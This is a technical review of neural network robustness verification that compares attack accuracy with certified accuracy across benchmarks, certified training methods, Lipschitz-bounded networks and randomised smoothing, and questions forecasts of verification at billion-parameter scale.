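Benchmark proposers often adjust the difficulty of their benchmarks. For a benchmark on power grids, they set the perturbation size and the allowed violation by testing whether PGD easily found a counterexample. According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, the proposers of a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller adjusted the size of the region to make the problem suitably hard for the time limit.

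The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the ViT benchmark. They removed every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could prove robust. They then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each network.

If a benchmark leaves out images that a simple verifier can prove robust, its scores can hide a difference in the gap between small and large networks. Suppose an attack fails on 600 of 1,000 images for each of two networks. The simple verifier proves 450 of those images on the small network and 100 on the large one, which leaves 150 and 500 images for the benchmarks. If a better verifier proves half of the images in each benchmark, it scores 50% on both, but its gap over all 1,000 images is 7.5 percentage points on the small network and 25 on the large one.

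A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it, and otherwise goes into an extended track. ViT and VGGNet16 were in the extended track in both 2024 and 2025, so neither affected a tool's regular score. The parameter counts of the four image-classification benchmarks in the table were also the same in both years. α,β-CROWN's wins in both competitions are therefore not evidence that verification had moved on to larger image classifiers.

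### Transformers

The ViT benchmark contains vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it uses softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The multiplication and the softmax are both harder to relax than a ReLU.

For a product xy in which x and y vary independently over ranges of length a and b, even the tightest convex relaxation is off by ab/4 at its worst point. Doubling both ranges quadruples this error. Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLU units, because a product is still curved after a split, so some error remains however often the verifier splits.

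The benchmark's two transformers are tiny. One has two layers and splits each photograph into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel), and they classify about 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The radius is 1/255, half of the usual 2/255. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. These transformers have roughly a fiftieth of the parameters of the CIFAR-100 networks, so architecture can limit verification long before parameter count does.

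Few tools attempt vision transformers. Of the seven ranked tools in 2025, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list the ViT benchmark among those they entered. False proofs are also a particular risk. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou, which came third in 2024, had a soundness problem on these transformers because its general-purpose optimiser could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The benchmark is badly suited to catching such errors, because the competition rejects a claimed proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample, but the proposers had removed the images on which PGD could find one. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the proposers' warning that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

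### The claim of verification above 100 million parameters

*Veriphi* claims to have scaled verification to "production-size models" with a network of 105.8 million parameters. The network assigns cargo to flights and racks for the Airbus Beluga, a transport aircraft. Deshmukh and colleagues tested ten problems, allowing perturbations of 5%, and report proofs for four and counterexamples for the other six, averaging 2.6 seconds per problem.

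The measured gap on this very large network is zero, but with only ten problems, a 95% confidence interval for the share that is robust runs from about 12% to 74%. The parameter count also overstates how hard the network is to verify. The network has 23,840 inputs, and its hidden layers have only 512 to 1,024 units. A single layer from the inputs to 1,024 units would hold 24 million parameters but add at most 1,024 unstable units.

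It is also unclear what the four proofs establish. The paper defines robustness as the correct class keeping the highest score, but concludes that the plan still satisfies the constraints on weight, space and timing. It does not explain how that conclusion follows from the definition.

The paper's MNIST results have a more serious problem. For the network trained with certified training, Deshmukh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 18% at a radius of 0.01 and 78% at 0.08. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so every image that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01, and linear bounds normally become tighter as the ball shrinks. They drew a new sample of 512 images for each radius, but sampling cannot explain a 60-point difference. Either the figures come from different networks, or the verifier or the reporting contains an error. Until someone finds out which, the ten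 Beluga results are very weak evidence that verification works at this size.

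## Training method and the gap between the best defences

Training method can affect a network's gap more than network size does. The three MNIST networks from Tjeng and colleagues that have very different solving times are an example at a radius of 0.1. The two smaller networks share an architecture and are almost equally robust to PGD, but robustness is much harder to prove for the adversarially trained one.

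| | Certified training | Adversarial training | Certified training, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 4,804 | 4,804 | 48,064 |
| Possibly unstable units per digit | 121 | 546 | 312 |
| Classes ruled out by bounds alone | 6.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Average time per digit | 3.5 s | 136 s | 46 s |
| Attack accuracy A | 95.89% | 95.90% | 97.38% |
| Certified accuracy V | 95.62% | 92.79% | 97.26% |
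| Gap | 0.27 points | 3.11 points | 0.12 points |

The adversarially trained network took about 39 times as long to verify as a network of the same architecture given certified training. The true ratio is higher, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,200 seconds per digit on about 300 digits for the adversarially trained network. Certified training left 65% of the smaller network's units off throughout the perturbation ball, compared with 18% after adversarial training, and a unit that is always off needs no relaxation. Certified training also nearly doubled the error without any attack, from 0.96% to 1.89%.

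### How certified training makes proofs easier

For one image, the usual training loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the margin over wrong class j. Adversarial training computes this loss on the altered image that an attack found. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound that holds over the whole ball, so the computed loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Training can then reduce the computed loss by making the network more robust or the bounds tighter.

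The most effective bounds for training are the loosest ones, which come from interval propagation. Tighter relaxations give a loss that can jump or change sharply as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how well a network suits interval bounds by its tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width that interval propagation gives. For example, if two units pass on the same input, which can move by ε either way, and the network outputs their difference, the output cannot move. Interval propagation still allows it to move by 2ε either way, so the tightness is 0. If the network outputs their sum instead, the tightness is 1, because the output can move by the full 2ε.

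Interval bounds are therefore exact only if no terms cancel. In a two-layer linear network, this means that the products of the weights along all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weights can then be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. A network this constrained can represent far fewer functions, which helps explain why interval training reduces accuracy so much.

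Newer methods use the interval bounds more sparingly. SABR runs an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the image it finds. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, while CC-IBP averages the margins:

margin used in training = (1 − α) × margin under attack + α × interval bound

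If the margin under attack is 1.5 and the interval bound is −10, the combined margin is 1.385 with α = 0.01 and −4.25 with α = 0.5. Typical values of α on CIFAR-10 are 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low loss does not guarantee that the trained network is robust. A sound verifier has to check the network after training, usually with branch and bound.

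### How tightness varies with width, depth and radius

For a two-layer linear network with random weights and d hidden units, tightness is close to √(π/(2d)). With 500 hidden units, it is about 0.056, so interval bounds are about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the number of hidden units halves the tightness. Each added pair of layers multiplies the loss of tightness, so tightness falls exponentially with depth. Measurements on untrained ReLU networks follow the same pattern.

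Mao and colleagues used interval training on CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers, for perturbations of up to 2/255, and found that the number of training images interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers. In deeper networks, tightness rose again and accuracy fell, which suggests that training used the extra layers' capacity to keep the bounds tight. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width kept raising certified accuracy on the training images, but by less with each increase.

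Extra width raised V on test images in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The exception was interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where V fell by 0.2 points. So a wider network can be slightly easier to certify under certified training, whereas β-CROWN's gap grew with width on the networks of Chiu and colleagues.

The training radius matters more than either. The next table compares five training methods on one four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier papers. COLT attacks relaxed versions of the hidden layers, and IBP-R adds a mild interval penalty to adversarial training.

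| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | V | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Interval | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

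Ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. But the highest V at 2/255 belongs to a network whose interval bounds are about 30 times too wide, because branch and bound can make up the difference. At 8/255 the methods with tight bounds certify more. (These figures are for a vanishingly small box around each image. On a small MNIST network they were within about 2% of the exact tightness at a radius of 0.1.)

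### One architecture under several kinds of training

Published results for training methods are hard to compare because research groups use different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used the main methods to retrain networks with the same seven-layer architecture, and verified them all with MN-BaB. The table includes EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

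| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | A | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | none of 10 images | at most 95.02 points |
| | Interval | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% | 0.50 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | none of 10 images | at most 72.42 |
| | Interval | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
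| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | none of 10 images | at most 42.48 |
| | Interval | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy is about 10 points lower than EDAC's and its accuracy under attack is about 5 points lower, but a verifier can prove nearly all of its remaining robustness. At 8/255, its ordinary accuracy is about 25 points lower than EDAC's.

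A small gap doesn't mean a network is good. Interval training has the smallest gap at both CIFAR-10 radii, but at 2/255 it also has the lowest V in the table, by more than 7 points. MTL-IBP's gap at that radius is 30 times as large, yet its network is better by every other measure.

The entries for adversarial training are weak evidence on their own. The verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, but even if it could certify 26% of all images, it would fail on all ten in a random sample about 5% of the time. The attacks also differ, since AutoAttack tested the adversarially trained networks, while PGD and MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples tested the others.

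Mao and colleagues raised V for interval training at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99% by correcting some common implementation errors, tuning the settings and retraining, though the choice of verifier may account for part of the rise. On MNIST at 0.3, the best published certified error of the newer methods had been about 8% lower than interval training's in relative terms, and treating the methods equally cut that advantage to 2.5%. A chart of the highest V each year would make such gains look like advances in verification.

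The certified networks also fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, MN-BaB did not certify 452 of the 10,000 digits on any of six networks. If the six failed independently, that number would be close to zero. Choosing the best of the six networks for each digit would raise V to only 95.48%, from 93.95% for the best single network.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

An adversarially trained network can help to train a certifiable one. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a teacher adversarially, then trains a student with the same architecture on a CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in the last hidden layer. The penalty applies to the student's activations under attack, widened towards their interval bounds by the same α as in the CC-IBP loss, so it also discourages loose bounds.

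| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | A (AutoAttack) | V, first 500 images | V, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | not tested |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | not tested |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | not tested |
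| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% | 27.88% |

The results on 500 images establish that the verifier fails to certify adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, at least within 600 seconds per image. On TinyImageNet, however, it certified 17.4% of the images without any certified training. The small radius and a stronger penalty on the size of the weights probably helped. Tjeng's group had already found that sparser weights make verification easier.

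The first 500 images are not representative of the whole test set. On TinyImageNet, the student's V on those images is higher than its A on the full set, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images.

In *CTBENCH*, certified training at 8/255 gave a slightly higher A than plain PGD training (36.11% against 35.93%). De Palma's teacher used PGD training on the same architecture and reached 41.62% at the same radius, so the earlier result probably reflects a weak PGD baseline.

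On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, learning from a teacher raised mean ordinary accuracy over six training runs from 79.83% to 81.59%, accuracy under attack (A) from 69.03% to 70.62%, and verified accuracy (V) from 63.51% to 64.43%. The gap between A and V widened from 5.52 to 6.19 points even though all three measures improved. At 8/255, only the gain in ordinary accuracy was clear. De Palma tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so all these figures may be slightly optimistic.

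### The best attacked network against the best certified one

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, contains a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top classifier in that copy has an attack accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255. The highest deterministic certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison of published results is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. The gap between these two is 30.68 points.

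The gap has since widened to about 33 points, because Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported an attack accuracy of about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training on extra generated images can raise SortNet's figure somewhat, and newer models may have raised either record.

The *CTBENCH* results help to explain where the 30.68 points come from:

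71.07 − 40.39 = (71.07 − 42.48) + (42.48 − 35.41) − (40.39 − 35.41)

The middle bracket, 7.07 points, is the gap between the best defences of each kind when both networks have the same seven-layer architecture and training images. The first bracket adds 28.59 points for the attacked network's much larger size, different training recipe and 50 million synthetic training images. The last bracket subtracts 4.98 points for SortNet's special architecture. Most of the gap therefore comes from resources that researchers have so far put into adversarial training but not into certified training.

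As with the invented networks P and Q, a better verifier could add little to the certified accuracy of a network trained for certification, at most 0.61 points for the MTL-IBP network. Verifiers can so far prove almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 for networks trained against attacks, even when the network has only seven layers.

The gap also grows when defences improve. One of RobustBench's example models, from 2019, has 59.53% accuracy under attack. The rise from that figure to 71.07% added 11.54 points to the gap between the best defences, even though no verifier got worse.

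### Lipschitz-bounded networks

SortNet is easy to certify because of its design. Each unit sorts the sizes of its shifted inputs and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does any sorted value, and so neither does the sum. The same then holds for the whole network. The correct class's score can fall and a wrong class's score can rise by at most ε each, so an image is robust if its margin exceeds 2ε, which is about 0.063 at ε = 8/255.

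Checking the robustness certificate of a Lipschitz-bounded network takes one run of the network, which has let researchers build such networks with a billion parameters. The check has no time limit that could be raised, and it doesn't split the problem into smaller cases.

The gap on such a network consists of images with a margin below 2ε on which the attack failed. Some have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Others are robust because the network amplifies changes less than its guarantee allows. For example, two layers may each pass on a change in full, but in different directions, so together they halve every change. The guarantee then requires twice the margin needed for robustness. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN's proofs show that robust digits accounted for at least 2.5 points of the 7-point gap under the Lipschitz bound.

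Limiting every layer also restricts what the network can learn, and whether this costs more than certified training depends on the test:

| Dataset and radius | V, SortNet | V, De Palma's student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 9.54% | 13.96% |

SortNet wins only at the largest radius, where its ordinary accuracy (54.84%) is also close to the student's. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius.

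### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing network. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p > 1/2, no change with a Euclidean size below

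σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989, which gives a radius of about 0.57. The certificate is therefore statistical, and an unlucky sample can produce a false one. At this confidence level, certifying 10,000 images would produce up to ten false certificates on average, even with no bug in the program.

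The certificate also does not cover the original network on its own, which may misclassify an image that the smoothed classifier gets right. Subtracting the smoothed classifier's V from the original network's A therefore compares two different classifiers, as the best-against-best gap does.

Measuring the gap properly requires an attack on the smoothed classifier. The gap has three sources. First, the attack may miss adversarial examples, which is likely because it has to estimate gradients from noisy samples. Second, the formula uses only p, so it gives the radius for the least robust network with that p, and the actual network may be robust at a larger radius. Third, the number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method can certify a radius of only 0.95 with σ = 0.25. A million copies raise that limit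 to 1.09.

This cap makes smoothing a poor fit for the largest-change norm. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean ball must have a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole box at 8/255, so smoothing with σ = 0.25 could not certify any image. Certifying even one would take noise nearly twice as strong, which makes the images much harder to classify.

### Must certifiability cost accuracy?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof that ReLU networks certifiable with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely.

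These results show that suitable networks exist, but not that they are small enough to use or that training can find them. With current methods, the loss of ordinary accuracy is negligible on easy problems and severe on hard ones. On MNIST at 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches an ordinary accuracy of 99.18%, against 99.50% for training that ignores robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures are 54.28% and 91.27%. Part of that difference comes from robustness itself, since EDAC reaches only 78.95%, and the other 25 points come from making robustness certifiable with current methods. De Palma's students recovered some of the loss through better training, but only about one point at 8/255.

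Researchers also disagree about what the certificates are worth. Mangal and colleagues argue that they end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence, and that resisting small input changes is a minimum requirement for any model used where security matters. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, reply that users may take "guaranteed" to mean more than it does. They also point out that certification can flag an input as vulnerable without showing whether anyone has tampered with it.

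A certificate doesn't settle that question either. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, and an attacker changes the image by less than ε so that the network misclassifies it. The altered image cannot receive a certificate of radius ε, because the original lies within ε of it and the network labels the two differently. But if the attacker changes the image by 2ε, the original is outside that radius, and a sound verifier may well certify the wrong answer. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of the altered one.

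V avoids this problem because it is measured on test images with known labels, but for the same reason it is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular new input. Certifying inputs as they arrive would also have to be fast. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound takes too long for real-time use, which leaves interval bounds, Lipschitz bounds and other methods that need less computation but often give lower certified accuracy.

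## Whether the gap can forecast verification of much larger models

Because the gap on small image classifiers has been shrinking, it is tempting to extend the trend to models hundreds or thousands of times larger. Such a forecast needs one rate for time and another for size. If the gap is now G₀ on a network of size n₀, the simplest formula for the gap t years from now on a network of size n is

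G(t, n) = G₀ × 2^(−t/h) × (n/n₀)^b

Here h is the time the gap takes to halve, and b sets how fast it grows with size. The formula rests on four premises:

- The gap tracks the quality of verifiers.
- It shrinks smoothly, so its past rate predicts its future one.
- Size is what makes a network hard to verify.
- Both rates hold far beyond the sizes and years that researchers have measured.

### One network, three forecasts

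There is a good argument that the gap tracks verifier quality. With the network, images, radius and attack fixed, only a change in V can change the gap. But an exponential forecast also depends on how much is left to prove, which the gap may overstate.

On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN (2021) and BICCOS (2024) give two measurements three years apart. If the decay is exponential, the halving time is

h = 3 × ln 2 / ln(gap in 2021 / gap in 2024)

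The table applies this to the published scores, the later re-runs on one machine, and the verifier part of the published gap. The last case assumes that R is 58% instead of the attack's upper bound of 65%.

| Figures used | 2021 | 2024 | Halving time | Falls to 1 point in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 17.5 points | 10.5 points | 4 years | 2038 |
| Re-runs | 18 points | 14 points | 8 years | 2055 |
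| Verifier part, if R is 58% | 10.5 points | 3.5 points | 2 years | 2027 |

These fits use only two points each and are meant only to show how sensitive the forecast is. An exponential curve can pass through any two positive values, so the data do not test whether the decay is exponential. The forecast date varies by 28 years across the rows, even though every row uses the same network, images and two verification methods.

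If R were 58%, 14 of the 200 images would have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Verifiers would have much less left to prove than the gap suggests, but the gap would stay at 7 points or more until a better attack found those examples. If R were 54.5%, the lowest value that BICCOS's proofs allow, verifiers would have nothing left to prove.

The forecast depends about as much on the starting result and the type of curve. PRIMA also appeared in 2021 and left a gap of 27 points, and starting from that gap cuts the halving time to 2.2 years. A straight line fitted to the published scores puts the gap at zero in 2028, but an exponential curve never reaches zero.

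Using only networks on which R is known would remove the uncertainty about R, but it would leave no trend to extend to larger models. R usually becomes known when a verifier settles every image, and by then the gap has closed. Such networks can still show how far earlier verifiers fell short.

### Sudden gains from new relaxations

The average gap on the seven networks from 2020 fell with each of the main verifiers, which is the best evidence that progress is smooth. But progress was not smooth in the Euclidean results. On the MNIST network CNN-small Adv, the improvement from β-CROWN to BICCOS implies that the gap halves about every 200 years, yet two years later the method of Chiu and colleagues had almost closed it.

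Averaging the gap over several benchmarks smooths out sudden changes on single benchmarks only if those changes happen at different times. The average gap over the five networks in that Euclidean comparison was 61.5 points with β-CROWN, 60.5 with BICCOS, 50.2 with the best verifier of 2025 on each network, and 10.6 with the 2026 method. The average also fell suddenly because the same oversized boxes had caused most of the failures on all five networks.

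The record includes three years of almost no progress as well as sudden gains, so the gains are not a reason for general optimism. Because gains can be sudden, a forecast would have to estimate how often new relaxations appear and how much of the gap each one closes, and one jump is not enough to estimate either.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

Complexity theory seems to offer a more principled forecast. Because verification is hard in the worst case, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, conclude that a complete verifier must in practice use a search whose worst-case time is exponential. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state that on some families of networks any complete verifier needs exponential time, and infer that methods which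 scale must be incomplete. (Known hardness theorems give the exponential bound only under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.)

The inference is too strong, because "some families" may not include the networks that people want to verify. Jia and Rinard's complete solver usually took milliseconds to determine whether a binarised network was robust on a given image.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) shows that the step with the worst theoretical complexity need not be the bottleneck in practice. The method trains a network so that its outputs provably avoid an unsafe region. One step solves a mixed-integer program, whose worst-case time doubles with each extra yes-or-no variable. Another computes a gradient, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size. The mixed-integer step did not take excessive time, while the gradient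 took 38.5% of the training time at the smallest network size, 10, and 97.9% at the largest, 240.

Measured growth in verification time is better evidence than the theorems. Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that α,β-CROWN's verification time rose eightfold with each added input. At that rate, a network with 15 inputs would take about eight years to verify, but the semidefinite program verified one in 13 seconds. The exponential trend was therefore specific to one method and is weak evidence of how long verification must take.

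The hardness theorems themselves supply no value for h or b.

### What size stands for

BICCOS's published results give two estimates of the exponent b. From CNN-A-Adv to CNN-B-Adv on CIFAR-10, the parameter count grows about tenfold and the gap grows from 1 point to 10.5, so b is about 1.02. CNN-A-Adv-4 and CNN-B-Adv-4 have the same two architectures but were trained with a larger radius. The gap grows from 1 point to 1.5 between them, so b is about 0.18. Extrapolating to a billion parameters, 500 times the size of CNN-B, gives gaps of about 6,000 points with the first estimate and 4.5 points with the second.

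A gap of 1 point is only two images, so both values of b are very uncertain. But even a precise estimate of b would not correct the first prediction, because a gap in accuracy cannot exceed 100 points and so cannot follow a power law for long.

Differences between architectures can also matter more than size. With β-CROWN and clipping, Zhou and colleagues proved 63% of the problems on the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the upper bound was 84%. On the competition's vision transformers, which have roughly a fiftieth of the parameters, they proved 61%, and the upper bound was 100%. The gap is 21 points on the larger networks and 39 on the smaller ones. Part of this difference arises because the proposers of the transformer benchmark removed easy and broken images from it.

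*Verified SHAP* (2026) suggests why parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes provable bounds on how much each input feature contributed to a network's output. In a test on a single input from one dataset, its running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters. The paper argues that size matters only indirectly, through the complexity of the decision boundary. For example, a linear function needs no splitting, however many parameters it has.

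Memory is a separate limit, and it does not simply follow parameter count either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, which has about 1.07 billion weights. The run needed 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 on each of two. They did not measure certified accuracy, so the result does not show that a verifier can prove anything useful at that size.

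Branch and bound can use far more memory for slopes than for weights. For every case it processes at once, the program stores a slope for each unit and each output it is bounding. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 units, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights between processors saved no memory. Splitting the calculation as well can halve the memory, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin's version uses interval bounds for some hidden units. This loosened CROWN's bounds by up to 5.6 on a four-layer MNIST network and by up to 792 on a six-layer one.

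Memory figures can also help check claims about size. Deshmukh and colleagues report a peak of 380 megabytes for their network of 105.8 million parameters. At the usual four bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take 423 megabytes. The program may have stored them at lower precision or kept some elsewhere, but the paper does not mention either.

The best case for using size is limited to networks that share an architecture and training method and are tested on the same kind of region. Among those networks, size may well predict how hard they are to verify, but very few published series meet these conditions.

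### What a percentage hides

V cannot fall below zero, so once a verifier fails on every image, looser bounds no longer change V and the gap equals A. To see how this affects a trend, suppose that in an invented series of networks, the average error in the proved margin triples each time network size quadruples.

| Relative size | Average error in margin | A | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
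| 4 | 1.5 | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| 16 | 4.5 | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| 64 | 13.5 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| 256 | 40.5 | 45% | 0% | 45 points |

From size 16 to size 256, the error grows ninefold while the gap shrinks by 25 points. Someone who plotted only the gap might conclude that verification becomes easier beyond a certain size.

The EDAC networks on CIFAR-10 are probably a milder case. If the verifier fails on all their images, the gap is 30 points smaller at 8/255 than at 2/255, but only because fewer images survive the attack. A network with an A of 10% cannot have a gap above 10 points, however weak the verifier is.

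At the other end, V stops rising when it reaches R, even if the verifier could handle a much larger network. A forecaster can fit an S-shaped curve that respects both limits, but this doesn't recover the information lost at those limits.

### Outside the measured range

Even a curve that fits the data well can fail soon beyond their range. For example, *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) describes a method that treats a chosen set of ReLU units exactly and relaxes the rest. On one MNIST image, the method took 2.6 seconds with no exact units, and 7.3, 11.1 and 16.3 seconds with one, two and three.

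Those four times fit both a linear and an exponential trend. Between none and three exact units, each unit added about 4.6 seconds, and at that rate 21 units would take about 100 seconds. But from one unit onwards, each unit multiplied the time by about 1.5, which would bring 21 units to almost seven hours. The steep exponential almost certainly did not continue, because the paper calls 21 to 24 units a good trade-off between time and accuracy, and its full plot has a flat stretch in the middle. The paper still describes the overall growth as exponential.

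Much larger models also often differ in architecture and task. Many are transformers, whose attention is harder to relax than ReLU units. For a model that writes text, researchers would first have to decide which input changes should not affect the output and what it means for the output to stay correct. Text has no agreed equivalent of the perturbation ball around a photograph.

The size of network a tool can verify also depends on exactly what is being proved. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that check a network's program code, including its floating-point arithmetic. These tools reach their limit at networks of 64 to 512 units, while tools that treat the arithmetic as exact can handle many thousands.

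The best reply is that some regularities in machine learning hold over large ranges of size. Networks built to be certifiable now provide an example.

### Billion-parameter certificates

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracy for networks with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. Each certificate covers every change to an image up to a given Euclidean radius. Hu and colleagues used two radii and trained separate networks for each.

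| Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Like SortNet, these networks are easy to certify because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt multiplies features only by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect them and so preserve distance. Ordinary convolutions would not preserve it. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some features sideways, up or down. Its activation takes the absolute value of some features, which also cannot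 increase distances. Checking a certificate therefore takes one run of the network at any depth or width.

On 400 of the ImageNet classes, at radius 1 and a depth of 32 layers, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the network grew from about 64 million parameters to 1 billion. Each doubling added a nearly constant 1.6 to 2.0 points. The gains from depth leveled off. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then slipped to 26.8% with 128.

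LipNeXt's certificates depend on its design, so these results don't extend the trend on CNN-B-Adv, which concerns how much verifiers can prove about networks not designed for verification. An ordinary network with a billion parameters has no built-in limit on how much its output can change when its input changes, so the certificate would not transfer to it.

The exact gap also cannot be calculated from this comparison, because Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results include ordinary and certified accuracy but not accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so the gap on the 2-billion-parameter networks is at most 15.8 points at the smaller radius and 18.6 at the larger one.

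Larger networks in Hu and colleagues' comparison do not always have higher certified accuracy, so size is not the main achievement either. On TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255, a 2023 network with 1.1 billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 23.2%. Another 2023 design reached 24.7% with 39 million parameters, and a LipNeXt with 64 million reached 32.0%. On ImageNet at the same radius, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of an earlier network with 86 million parameters, although the earlier network trained on extra generated images.

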